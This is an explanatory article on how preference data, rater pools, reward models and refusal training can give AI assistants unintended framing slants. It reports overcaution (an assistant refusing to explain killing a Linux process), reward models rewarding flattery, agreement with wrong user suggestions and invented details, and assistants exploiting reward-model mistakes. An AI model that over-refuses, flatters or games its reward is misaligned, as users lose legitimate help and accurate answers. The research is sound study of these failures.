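# How reward models and uneven refusals slant AI assistants without anyone intending it

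## How assistants are trained and what a framing tilt is

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model that a developer has trained to answer questions and carry out requests in conversation. When it writes about a person, a party or an institution, it makes choices that the facts do not settle, such as what to put first, which claims to qualify with "reportedly", and how much room to give criticism. An assistant may make these choices differently for comparable subjects. Here, framing tilt means a difference in emphasis, wording, caveats or depth between a model's answers about such subjects that is consistently in the same direction.

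A developer could tilt an assistant on purpose. Ordinary training can also tilt it without anyone choosing the direction, through many thousands of small judgements about which of two answers is better.

Scholars of media, bargaining, juries and voting all use the word "framing", but Druckman (2001) observed that it seldom has a precise or consistent meaning. In one of the best-known definitions, reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, the communication scholar Robert Entman said that a writer frames a subject by selecting certain aspects of it and making them more prominent in the text. He added that this selection promotes a particular interpretation, moral judgement or remedy. A framing tilt may well have that effect on a reader, but the term also covers cases where nobody is trying to promote anything.

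Researchers also distinguish two kinds of frame, as *Equivalence and emphasis frames* explains. An equivalence frame rewords the same information, such as changing "nine in ten patients survive" to "one in ten patients dies". An emphasis frame focuses on a different aspect of the same issue. A framing tilt can take either form.

### An invented example

Suppose one user asks an assistant for a short description of the Northern Farmers' Union, and another asks in the same words about the Southern Farmers' Union. Both unions are fictional, and their records are identical and equally well documented. The assistant replies to the two users as follows:

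> The Northern Farmers' Union dates from 1962 and has 40,000 members. In 2015 it won them a guaranteed milk price. It paid a fine in 2019 for filing its accounts late.

> The Southern Farmers' Union, which paid a fine in 2019 for filing its accounts late, was founded in 1962. It reports 40,000 members and says it won a guaranteed milk price for them in 2015.

Both answers contain the same four facts, and neither contains a false sentence. But the second answer opens with the fine, then presents the union's size and main achievement as the union's own claims. Two prompts like these, which differ only in the group, person or position named, form a matched pair.

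The two prompts must share their wording because the way a question is framed can also affect the answer. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that people decide differently when logically equivalent options are worded differently. *FramingQA* (2026) is a benchmark for the same weakness in language models, which may change their answer to a factual question when the user builds an assumption into it. A framing tilt is framing introduced by the assistant's answer rather than the user's question, and an examiner can only see it clearly if the questions are worded evenly.

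One pair proves very little. A language model picks its words by a weighted draw, so the same prompt can yield the fine first on Monday and last on Tuesday. The layout of a prompt matters as well: Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, notes that models give inconsistent or invalid responses when only the formatting changes. To separate a tilt from this random variation, an examiner can give each answer a score s, such as the number of hedging phrases in it, and then take the average of

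s(answer about the southern organisation) − s(answer about the northern one)

over many pairs, many rewordings and many repeated draws. Chance differences shrink towards zero in the average, while a tilt remains.

A framing tilt also differs from an openly stated opinion. If the assistant wrote that the Southern Farmers' Union was the less trustworthy of the two, the reader would see the judgment and could dispute it. Tests that make a model agree or disagree with political statements are meant to detect such opinions, but Tam (2026) points out in *The Neutral Mask* that they remove the option of a balanced reply. A model may take a side on such a test but not in free prose. An answer can also list arguments on both sides and still have a tilt, because one side has to come first and the arguments may not get equal care.

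Factual error is easier to separate from a framing tilt, at least in principle, because an examiner can find a wrong date by checking a single answer against a record. The paragraph on the Southern Farmers' Union would pass such a check, and a reader would see the difference only by comparing it with its paired paragraph.

A consistent difference is not always a fault. If southern unions really had paid ten times as many fines, an assistant that put the fines first would be reflecting a real difference. Deciding whether two subjects are comparable requires knowing about both, and people often disagree.

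### What "unintended" means

A tilt is unintended if no person chose it and the model does not pursue it as a goal. A tilt can be unintended even if many of the decisions that led to it were deliberate.

Individual ratings and rules are nearly always deliberate. A rater, a person or model that judges which of two answers is better, picks the more carefully worded one because it seems better. Developers also intend the content rules they write, which set out what the assistant should answer, limit or decline.

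A deliberate rule can have an unintended effect when the training examples are skewed. Suppose a rule requires careful attribution whenever an organisation is in a legal dispute, and most of the disputes in the training examples happen to involve southern organisations. The model may learn to attribute claims cautiously whenever a southern organisation comes up, even when there is no dispute. Most accidental slants from training probably arise this way.

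A model could in principle slant its answers because it aims to change what users believe. Slant with such an aim behind it, whether the model's or its developer's, is called goal-directed steering. Slant can also be a habit learned in training, which requires no aim. If hedged answers about southern unions scored well in training, the model will tend to hedge about southern unions.

The line between intended and unintended tilts is not perfectly sharp. A tilt may arise unintentionally, but if a developer measures it and releases the model anyway, it persists at least partly because the developer accepted it.

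### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict text. They give it an enormous body of writing and adjust it so that each next token (a word or a piece of one) becomes more probable given the tokens before it. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training methods that follow, gives the example of a large base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model outputs George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about executive orders, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

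Base models also continue a text in the voice that usually follows its opening. Tam shows a small base model completing "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and a sentence on abortion access with "a right, not a privilege". The assistant version of the same model describes the health proposal and begins its abortion answer by calling the topic complex and sensitive. So base models already contain slants in many directions before any rater has seen an answer.

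Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. In the first stage, the developer usually collects prompts with good replies and trains the model to imitate the replies, using the same next-token method as before. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the pattern for the field, used about 10,000 examples by Lambert's account. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million, most of which came from other models. A model trained this way learns the replies' habits of ordering and hedging along with their content.

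*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, describes the limits of example answers. Good ones are expensive, and there is no single correct example to copy for qualities such as tone, politeness and harmlessness. People also find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore collect preference data. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one, and the record keeps the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Some interfaces let the rater mark how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training.

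Lambert stresses that a "chosen" answer is better than the alternative but not necessarily correct. Both answers may be wrong, or both may be right. When both are right, as in the farmers' unions example, the rater has little besides framing to judge them by.

The record of a rater's choice does not include the reason for it. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public collection of human ratings. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was more up to date, longer and included a caveat. A learning algorithm cannot tell from the label alone which of these features earned the preference.

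### The reward model

Raters cannot judge every answer that a model produces in training, so developers train a reward model to substitute for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. Developers usually make a reward model from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs the score. The reward model therefore starts with everything its base model learned from text.

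The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the preference data as probable as possible under this formula.

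The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer changes no probability, so a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. The same is true within each prompt. The developer could add ten points to every answer about the Southern Farmers' Union and leave the northern scores alone, and the model would fit the data equally well, because each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, never between an answer about the south and one about the north. This matters for framing because the reward model may learn that a hedge is worth half a point in one case and nothing in the other, and ordinary preference data contain no comparison that would directly expose the inconsistency.

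### Optimisation

In the optimisation step, the assistant writes several answers to each of a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make the wording of high-scoring answers more probable. The cycle then repeats. Without a constraint, the assistant would drift towards whatever scores well, including answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore have the algorithm maximise the average score minus a penalty that grows as the assistant moves away from the model it started as.

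When training penalizes an assistant for departing from its starting model, the size of a preference matters as well as its direction, because only a large gap in score can outweigh the penalty for a large departure. Elle therefore goes too far in arguing that, since only relative scores count, any two reward models with the same rankings would train the same assistant.

### Newer methods

Many developers now skip part of this process by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023. DPO uses the same comparisons to adjust the assistant directly, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, and Lambert describes it as learning a reward model at its core. A slant in the preference data can therefore reach the assistant this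 way too. Tam notes, for example, that Meta's post-training of Llama 3.1 used example answers, DPO and rejection sampling, but no reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, a reward model typically picks the best of several candidate answers for the assistant to imitate.

AI feedback replaces some or all of the human ratings with another model's judgements. In constitutional AI, the version Anthropic introduced, a model compares two answers using a written principle. The appeal is largely cost, since Lambert puts a human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and a model's at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI data have little noise but much bias. Human data fit that rule only if the raters have different quirks that cancel out, whereas a single AI judge repeats the same quirks in every record.

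Rewards from checkable answers need no rater. A program compares the final number with the known solution of a mathematics problem, or runs a piece of code against tests, and awards one point or none. Developers use this method to train current reasoning models, and it takes a growing share of computing, but it seldom applies to framing. A program can confirm that an answer contains a disclaimer or stays under 200 words, but it has no answer key for whether the fine should come before the milk price. Developers still depend on somebody's preference or a written rule to decide that.

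### Refusals

Refusal training teaches the assistant which requests to decline, and it can happen at more than one stage. Developers include refusals among the example answers and instruct raters to prefer a refusal to a harmful reply. The assistant may then refuse outright or only partially, by declining part of the request, redirecting it or replacing it with caveats. Lambert recalls a 2023 assistant that would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine computing task, on the grounds that harming living beings is wrong. He objects to blaming the training algorithm for such cases. The developer's guidelines for the training data determine how readily the assistant refuses. After training, hidden instructions and separate safety filters can also change what the user sees.

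Several steps would therefore have shaped the paragraph about the Southern Farmers' Union. Human or artificial raters preferred some answers to others, and may have shared a lean. A reward model turned their choices into scores and may have added preferences left over from its base model. Optimisation then made high-scoring wording more common, and the refusal rules decided which subjects got a full answer. A slant can enter at any of these points, and one that enters early can grow later. An output audit examines only a model's answers, not the steps that produced them.

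## How the people who rate answers shape the preference data

A rater's background can affect the preference data at several steps. The developer recruits raters, writes their guidelines, and chooses which prompts and answers they see. Raters then judge the answers, and the developer pools their conflicting judgements. Raters' backgrounds can therefore tilt an assistant even if each rater is trying to be fair.

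### Recruitment, guidelines and what raters see

Raters are typically crowdworkers, and developers usually screen them before hiring. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected what earlier papers had reported about the raters at two developers. About half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and most were young, predominantly aged 25 to 34. Anthropic's raters were largely white. OpenAI selected people who often agreed with each other, and they agreed 76% of the time. Anthropic selected people who wrote well, expecting them to judge well too, and they agreed only 63% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

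Both companies' figures date from around 2022, so they describe the raters of early assistants and may not describe those of 2026. They cover nationality, age and ethnicity but not political views, religion or which raters judged which topics. Lodoen and Orchard wrote in 2025 that a user has no way of knowing who a model's annotators are. Someone who suspects that raters caused a particular slant will therefore struggle to check this against the makeup of the rater pool.

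A company that screens raters for agreement with each other gets more consistent data, but it also loses people who see things differently. The remaining raters may share attitudes that nobody screened for, such as a feeling that a trade union's claims need more careful attribution than a ministry's.

Rating guidelines usually ask for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, but raters interpret these words differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on preference data.) Each rater may be consistent, so asking them the same question twice would not reveal the difference. Raters' beliefs about the system also affect their preferences. In a human study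 in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), changing what people believed the AI agent could do changed their preferences.

The choice of prompts determines which subjects get any comparisons at all. When raters write their own prompts, the subjects depend on who the raters are. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, found that participants in the United States asked about abortion more often than those in any other region, and that older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people. Raters can also choose only among the answers they are shown. If both descriptions of the Southern Farmers' Union open with the fine, no rater can vote for one that opens with the milk price.

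### What pooling does to disagreement

Suppose 100 raters compare two descriptions of the Southern Farmers' Union. Answer A puts the fine first, answer B puts it last, and 60 raters prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting scores are those that give A a 60% chance of winning:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

The 40 raters who chose B may have found A unfair, clumsy, or misleading about what the union mostly does. The data doesn't include their reasons, and their votes only narrow the gap. The gap would also be 0.405 if all 100 raters were close to indifferent and each picked A six times out of ten, so the reward model cannot distinguish a divided pool from a mild lean that everyone shares.

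The gap can change a lot depending on which raters are recruited. If 70 of the 100 raters preferred A, it would be 0.847, more than double. If only 40 did, it would be −0.405, and the reward model would favour putting the fine last. How much of the gap reaches the assistant depends on the optimisation that follows.

With more than two answers, pooling works like an election. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what they call hidden context, meaning anything that influences a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input. The rater's identity is one example, and the rater's reading of the guidelines is another. They proved that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks answers by their Borda count. In an election under the Borda rule, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every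 rival ranked below. For an answer a, the equivalent is its average chance of winning a comparison:

BC(a) = average over all answers b of P(a beats b)

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs of answers and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. Its scores may differ from the Borda counts, but they rank the answers in the same order.

This order can differ from what a majority wants. Suppose there is also an answer C, which leaves out the fine. The 60 raters who want the fine to be prominent rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 also want the fine mentioned, but they think opening with it is worse than omitting it, so they rank the answers B, C, A. The results are as follows.

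| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A (fine first) | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B (fine last) | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C (no fine) | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

A beats each rival head-to-head, yet B gets the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), which reviews this link between training and voting, notes that the Borda rule can fail to elect such a winner. Without C in the comparisons, A would have scored highest, by 0.405. So the answers that the developer happened to show can decide which framing scores best, even if no rater changes their mind. The paper adds that real elections have fixed candidates, whereas a language model can write endlessly many answers and itself changes while the developer collects data.

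In this example the Borda rule happens to favour the minority. It does less for a minority that cares intensely about something the majority mildly dislikes. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that when an answer mentions the grant, 80 of 100 customers lose one unit of benefit each and the other 20 gain 20 units each. The gains total 400 units and the losses 80. But 80% of the votes go to the answer that leaves the grant out, which gives that answer a lead in score of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. If the 20 students gained 200 units each instead, the votes and the scores would be exactly the same.

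But pooling is often harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if hidden differences between raters add the same kind of random variation to every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average benefit, which is what many people would want. Pooling causes problems when the differences are concentrated on particular answers, as they are with grant information. No algorithm can fix this in general, because comparisons alone do not contain enough information to recover the average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not argue that the strongest feelings should win, since catering to a small group with extreme preferences could be dangerous. Their result also implies that raters can sometimes gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

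### How much groups of raters differ

The PRISM dataset links people's preferences among AI answers to their backgrounds and values. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples of 300 each that roughly matched the British and American censuses. Participants described their backgrounds and values, then talked with 21 language models about anything they liked, about their values, or about a subject that divides their community. For each opening prompt, a participant saw up to four answers and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a hidden score from 1 to 100. Participants received no guidelines on what made a good answer. The researchers instructed the models to stay under 50 words so that length would not dominate the ratings. Although the participants came from many countries, they were English-speaking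 crowdworkers and skewed white, Western and educated.

The models' ranking changed with the group rating them. PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because random samples of 100 people also reshuffled the top ten. Participants also disagreed on the answers when they asked identical questions, such as whether God exists, which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked.

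Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group of raters choose one model for everybody. A model chosen by 100 American men tended to be worse for the American sample as a whole than one chosen by 100 people drawn from the whole sample. A model chosen by 100 white Americans was, if anything, slightly better for the whole sample on average, but worse for non-white participants. No choice suited everyone, since in the American sample even the most popular model's answer had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among those on screen.

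Other work suggests that demographics explain rather little about how people rate texts. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had labelled texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained a language model to predict each person's labels. Including a rater's age, gender, race and education in the input improved predictions slightly. Including an identity number for the rater helped much more, and adding demographics to the number gave no substantial further improvement. For raters who were not in the training data, demographics gave almost no advantage over the text alone. The slight improvement from demographics came mainly from people with unusual combinations of traits, which the model could use to identify them individually.

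Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a study of advice, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They asked 550 raters to choose between two courses of action in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. On average, English and American raters both chose the more empathetic action 42% of the time, and men and women differed by two percentage points. The largest gap between age groups was about six points. But most of the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and the dilemmas were personal rather than political. Differences between groups can also cancel out when averaged over hundreds of dilemmas, for example if one group favoured frankness at work and tact at home while another did the reverse.

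These findings conflict less than they seem to. Orlikowski and colleagues measured how well a group label predicts one person's judgement, whereas a tilt depends on the average of a whole pool. In a large pool, individual differences largely cancel out, but a small shared preference remains. Suppose one group prefers a certain framing 55% of the time and another group is evenly split. Knowing a rater's group would barely help predict a single vote. But a pool drawn entirely from the first group would produce a gap of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, and a pool drawn from the second would produce none.

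Taubenfeld and colleagues did compare averages and found them close, so their results are harder to explain away. A rater's background probably matters most when the text concerns the rater's own group. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research on one such case, how LGBTQ raters judge homophobic comments. For most other subjects, replacing raters of one nationality with raters of another might change framing little, and shared guidelines could easily matter more.

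### Raters who disagree with themselves

Pooling also assumes that each vote reflects a preference the rater actually holds. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this by comparing the scores people gave when they rated nearly identical material more than once. They counted a difference of at least 15 points on the 100-point scale as inconsistent. In PRISM, 20% of the pairs were inconsistent, compared with 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. One PRISM participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. One PluriHarms rater scored a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

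Some of these raters probably had no preference to report, since there is little to like or dislike in a greeting. Others seem to have formed a view on the spot. One participant asked whether Kanye West was a good role model and scored the same neutral reply 87 one time and 54 another. A neutral reply can seem balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which thought comes first. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of 44 inconsistent repeats as having no preference behind them and 14 as views formed on the spot. That sample is very small, and their test of rewording in PluriHarms used only seven pairs of prompts.

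Random inconsistency weakens a tilt instead of creating one. If 40 of every 100 votes on the farmers' union were coin tosses and the rest still split 60 to 40, answer A would win 56% of the time, and the gap would shrink from 0.405 to 0.241. Inconsistency creates a tilt only when it leans one way. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the less consistent half of PluriHarms raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

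The scale might explain part of that link. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so strict raters will tend to look consistent. A developer who cleans the data by removing inconsistent raters could therefore make an assistant stricter about harm without intending to. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing these raters makes a better reward model, but they found that demographics, ideology and psychological traits predicted very little about who was inconsistent.

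People's general wishes for an AI assistant look steadier than their scores for a particular answer, which can differ from one day to another. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 of the PRISM participants two years later and showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

Stress could be another source of a shared lean. Raters who spend weeks reading distressing material might gradually come to prefer different answers, such as those with a warmer or more cautious tone. If many raters worked under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction, and pooling their ratings would not cancel the shift. This is only a hypothesis, but a developer could test it by showing raters the same pairs of answers at the start and end of such a period and comparing them with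 a second group who rated harmless material in between.

### When models do the rating

Language models now do much of the rating, so the backgrounds of human raters explain less of the preference data than they once did. How much the data changes depends on how closely a model's ratings match those of the people it replaces.

Simulated rankings can be very close to human ones in aggregate. Kirk and colleagues had 530 returning participants talk to four assistants without knowing which was which, then rank them. They also gave each participant's profile to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it to rank the same conversations in that person's place. Across all participants, the strength of preference for each assistant in the simulated rankings had a 0.99 correlation with that in the human rankings. But the simulation picked the participant's own favourite only 40% of the time, compared with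 25% for guessing. Participants' own scores and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Because pooling discards individual differences, a developer who looked only at totals might not notice that the simulation had lost them.

Models' answers also vary less than people's. Taubenfeld and colleagues put their dilemmas to 25 models, 20 times each. Where the human raters were evenly divided, repeated answers from a single model favoured the same action more than 91% of the time on average. Single answers from ten models of different families agreed more than 83% of the time. If a model judged framings as one-sidedly as it gave this advice, it would raise the reward gap on an evenly split question from zero to about ln(0.91/0.09) = 2.31. This figure is only an illustration, because the models were told to commit to one action and giving advice is a different task from comparing answers.

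A model rater's uniform view may resemble some people's views more than others'. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) had four small open models label harmful content and compared the models' errors with the labelling habits of human annotators. They measured the share of each demographic group that fell among the quarter of annotators most similar to the model. With no bias, that share would be about 25% for every group. It was typically about 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and about 21 or 22% for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. These men were the largest group in the dataset, so a shortage of such annotators does not explain why the models were less similar to them.

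Lai and colleagues suspect that the base models' training text caused the pattern, but they did not test this. The pattern also depends on which data they used to build the models' profiles. It was nearly identical across models when they used three datasets other than the annotators' own, but the closest group changed from one model to the next when they used the annotators' dataset. They also described each annotator and each model with only three numbers, which leaves little room for finer differences.

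People still influence models that rate answers, but less directly. They may have supplied the ratings used to train the judging model, and they write the principles it applies. Ghafouri and colleagues add that human judgements remain central in safety training, personalisation and evaluation. But a current assistant's slant could come from the base model on which the judging model was built, with no hired rater involved.

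### Broader recruitment and separate models

The obvious remedy for a narrow pool of raters is to recruit more widely, and Kirk and colleagues came close to testing this. They trained one version of a small Llama model on the pooled preferences of all PRISM participants, and another that also learned a separate profile for each participant. In blind comparisons of first answers, returning participants chose the individual version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5% and the original model 22.0%. They chose a fourth version, which received a written description of the user, 17.7% of the time.

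Most of the improvement came from PRISM's pooled feedback, and fitting the model to each person added little. But the experiment had no version trained on a narrow pool, so it cannot show how much the raters' diversity contributed. Both trained versions also wrote longer and more flattering answers than the original, and much of the pooled version's advantage disappeared after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. People from 52 countries may still share a preference for long, agreeable answers, which wider recruitment would not correct.

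Even a perfectly representative pool of raters would not protect small groups. A group that makes up 5% of the population would cast about 5% of the votes, and the reward model would still have no information about how much the outcome mattered to them. In the Pell Grant example, the raters were the assistant's own customers, so the pool already matched its users, but the low-income students were still outvoted. Wider recruitment would help most where the current raters don't represent the people who use the assistant.

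Another approach is to stop forcing all raters into one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range is a sign that raters may have disagreed for a hidden reason. The researchers tested the method on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without showing the reward model which criterion applied. The share of the variation in scores explained by the answers themselves fell from 0.89 and 0.77 on the separate halves to 0.53 on the mixture, so the method detected the hidden difference.

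They then scored each answer by the low end of the reward model's range for it. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful replies, a standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time, and the best cautious version did so 13% of the time. The cautious version was two points less accurate on helpfulness than the standard model. However, the hidden difference in this test was between two sets of instructions, and differences between groups of people may be harder to detect.

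A developer could also train a separate reward model for each group of raters. Orlikowski and colleagues found evidence against grouping raters by demographics, since a model that learned from some members of a group was hardly any better at predicting other members' ratings. Separate profiles for individuals avoid that problem but require ratings from each person. For a user who has given none, the individual version that Kirk and colleagues trained uses a generic profile learned from all the raters.

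## How reward models acquire preferences nobody specified

A reward model can acquire preferences that none of its raters hold, even if the raters are representative and never contradict themselves. Preference data leave out the raters' reasons, so the model can learn to reward anything that tends to accompany winning answers. Unintended preferences can also come from the language model on which the reward model is built, which already treats some words as more likely than others.

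### Credit for features that accompany good answers

Imagine raters who care only about accuracy, and who pick the more accurate answer 80% of the time. In their data, every accurate answer also happens to contain a caveat, and no inaccurate answer does. A very simple reward model might add up points for the two features:

r = w₁ × (accurate) + w₂ × (has a caveat)

Each bracket is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Every comparison is between an answer with both features and an answer with neither, so the gap in score is always w₁ + w₂. An 80% chance of winning requires a gap of 1.386, as in the Pell Grant example, but any two weights that add up to 1.386 fit the data equally well.

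| Points for accuracy | Points for a caveat | Accurate answer with caveat beats inaccurate one without | Adding a caveat to one of two equally accurate answers makes it win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.386 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.693 | 0.693 | 80% | 67% |
| 0 | 1.386 | 80% | 80% |

All three rows fit the data equally well, and a million more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish them. If both weights start at zero, ordinary training raises them equally and ends at the middle row. The reward model then adds 0.693 points to any answer with a caveat, although no rater preferred caveats. In a real reward model, with hundreds of millions or billions of weights, how training divides the reward between the two features probably depends on which is easier to detect, and a caveat is easier to detect than accuracy.

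Real data are less extreme, because some accurate answers lack caveats, and comparisons that include them help separate accuracy from caveats. But they don't entirely solve the problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions can fit the same comparisons, no matter how many there are, so an irrelevant feature may be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

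*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) traced such features from training data to finished reward models. It examined 2,500 comparisons from a public collection, assembled by the company Skywork, that many open reward models use. When only one of the two answers contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. If nothing else distinguished the answers, these rates would make a list worth 0.64 points and jargon 0.18. But raters may have preferred well-informed answers, which are more likely to contain technical terms, rather than the jargon itself.

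Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while changing little else. The model then rewrote each result back into a plain version, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models trained on the Skywork collection scored the pairs too. On average, the added features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, which means people slightly disliked the additions while the reward model gave them higher scores.

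The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall. Disagreement was lowest for lists, at about 15%, because people liked lists too. It was above 50% for jargon and for vagueness, defined here as making many general claims instead of a few specific ones. For example, a vague answer about exercise included the phrase "supports health, and enhances well-being", while the plain version mentioned visceral fat and diabetes risk.

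The imbalance in the training data was much larger for lists than for jargon, but the distortion was larger for jargon. How often a feature appears in preferred responses therefore does not by itself predict what a reward model will overvalue. Something else must contribute, such as how easily the model can detect a feature or what it learned before training on preference data.

The result for flattery was different. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did (about 50% of the time), but three commercial language models acting as judges chose them roughly 75 to 85% of the time. These models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may behave differently. If a developer uses such a judge to produce preference data, the next reward model will learn from the judge's choices.

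### Surface preferences in recent reward models

Developers have known for years that reward models tend to favour long answers, and they have tried to correct this. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward model from 2023 (called DeBERTa in the paper) and four recent ones, including the leader of a public ranking called RewardBench 2. Each test item was a school mathematics problem with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer padded to nearly three times that length. If length did not matter, both correct answers would beat the wrong one equally often.

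DeBERTa scored padded answers higher, but several of the recent models more often scored a wrong answer above a correct one when the correct one was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had selected to remove the preference for length, which seems to have overcorrected some models. The direction also depends on the test. Over a broad set of prompts, one of these recent models still tended to score longer answers higher, though those answers may also have been better.

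All five reward models favoured confident wording. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers, and every model scored a wrong answer higher without the phrase than with it. When they added the phrase to the correct answer only, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. This is compatible with the preference for vagueness, because a vague answer can still be confident. A reward model with both preferences would give a low score to an admission of doubt and a high score to a broad claim that nobody can check.

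The order of options mattered too. When Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between positions A and D in multiple-choice questions, results varied by 2 to 28%, depending on the model. DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option.

The test for agreement with the user took only questions that a reward model had answered correctly unaided and added a user's suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models agreed with it between 24% and 63% of the time. A recent model from the Allen Institute for AI reached 58%, so newer models are not always much better. That model also agreed with correct suggestions almost every time. DeBERTa agreed with correct and incorrect suggestions about equally often (60% and 63%), which looks more like general confusion when a suggestion is present than like deference.

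Some reward models also score answers higher or lower for resembling the style of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers written by 24 language models and calculated how probable each answer was according to ten language models. An answer that is unusually probable for one Llama model, compared with the other nine, roughly matches that model's style. The correlation between this relative probability and the reward averaged only about 0.1, ignoring its sign. For some pairs of reward model and language model, it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, which corresponds to 4 to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranked answers. Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models acquire these preferences because particular language models wrote many of the answers in their training data.

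All of these tests looked for features that researchers had already thought of. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead had language models search for features that raised scores from the Skywork reward model that led RewardBench 2. One language model compared high-scoring and low-scoring answers and proposed features that might explain the difference. Others rewrote answers to add each feature. The search kept features that raised the score but that Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged to make the answer worse, and then tried variations on them.

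On prompts asking for opinions on politicians and political events, the search started with spelling mistakes because one sampled answer happened to contain a typo. Mistakes lowered the score by 0.40 points. After several variations, the search arrived at triple spaces between words, which raised the score by 0.41 points even though the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. The effect appeared on most conversational topics, but not all. Probably no rater or rating guideline asked for triple spaces.

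A more worrying preference was for invented details in answers to questions about events that never happened. When the rewriters added such details, the reward model's score rose by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of that size would win about 93% of comparisons, but the judge preferred the invented version only 16% of the time.

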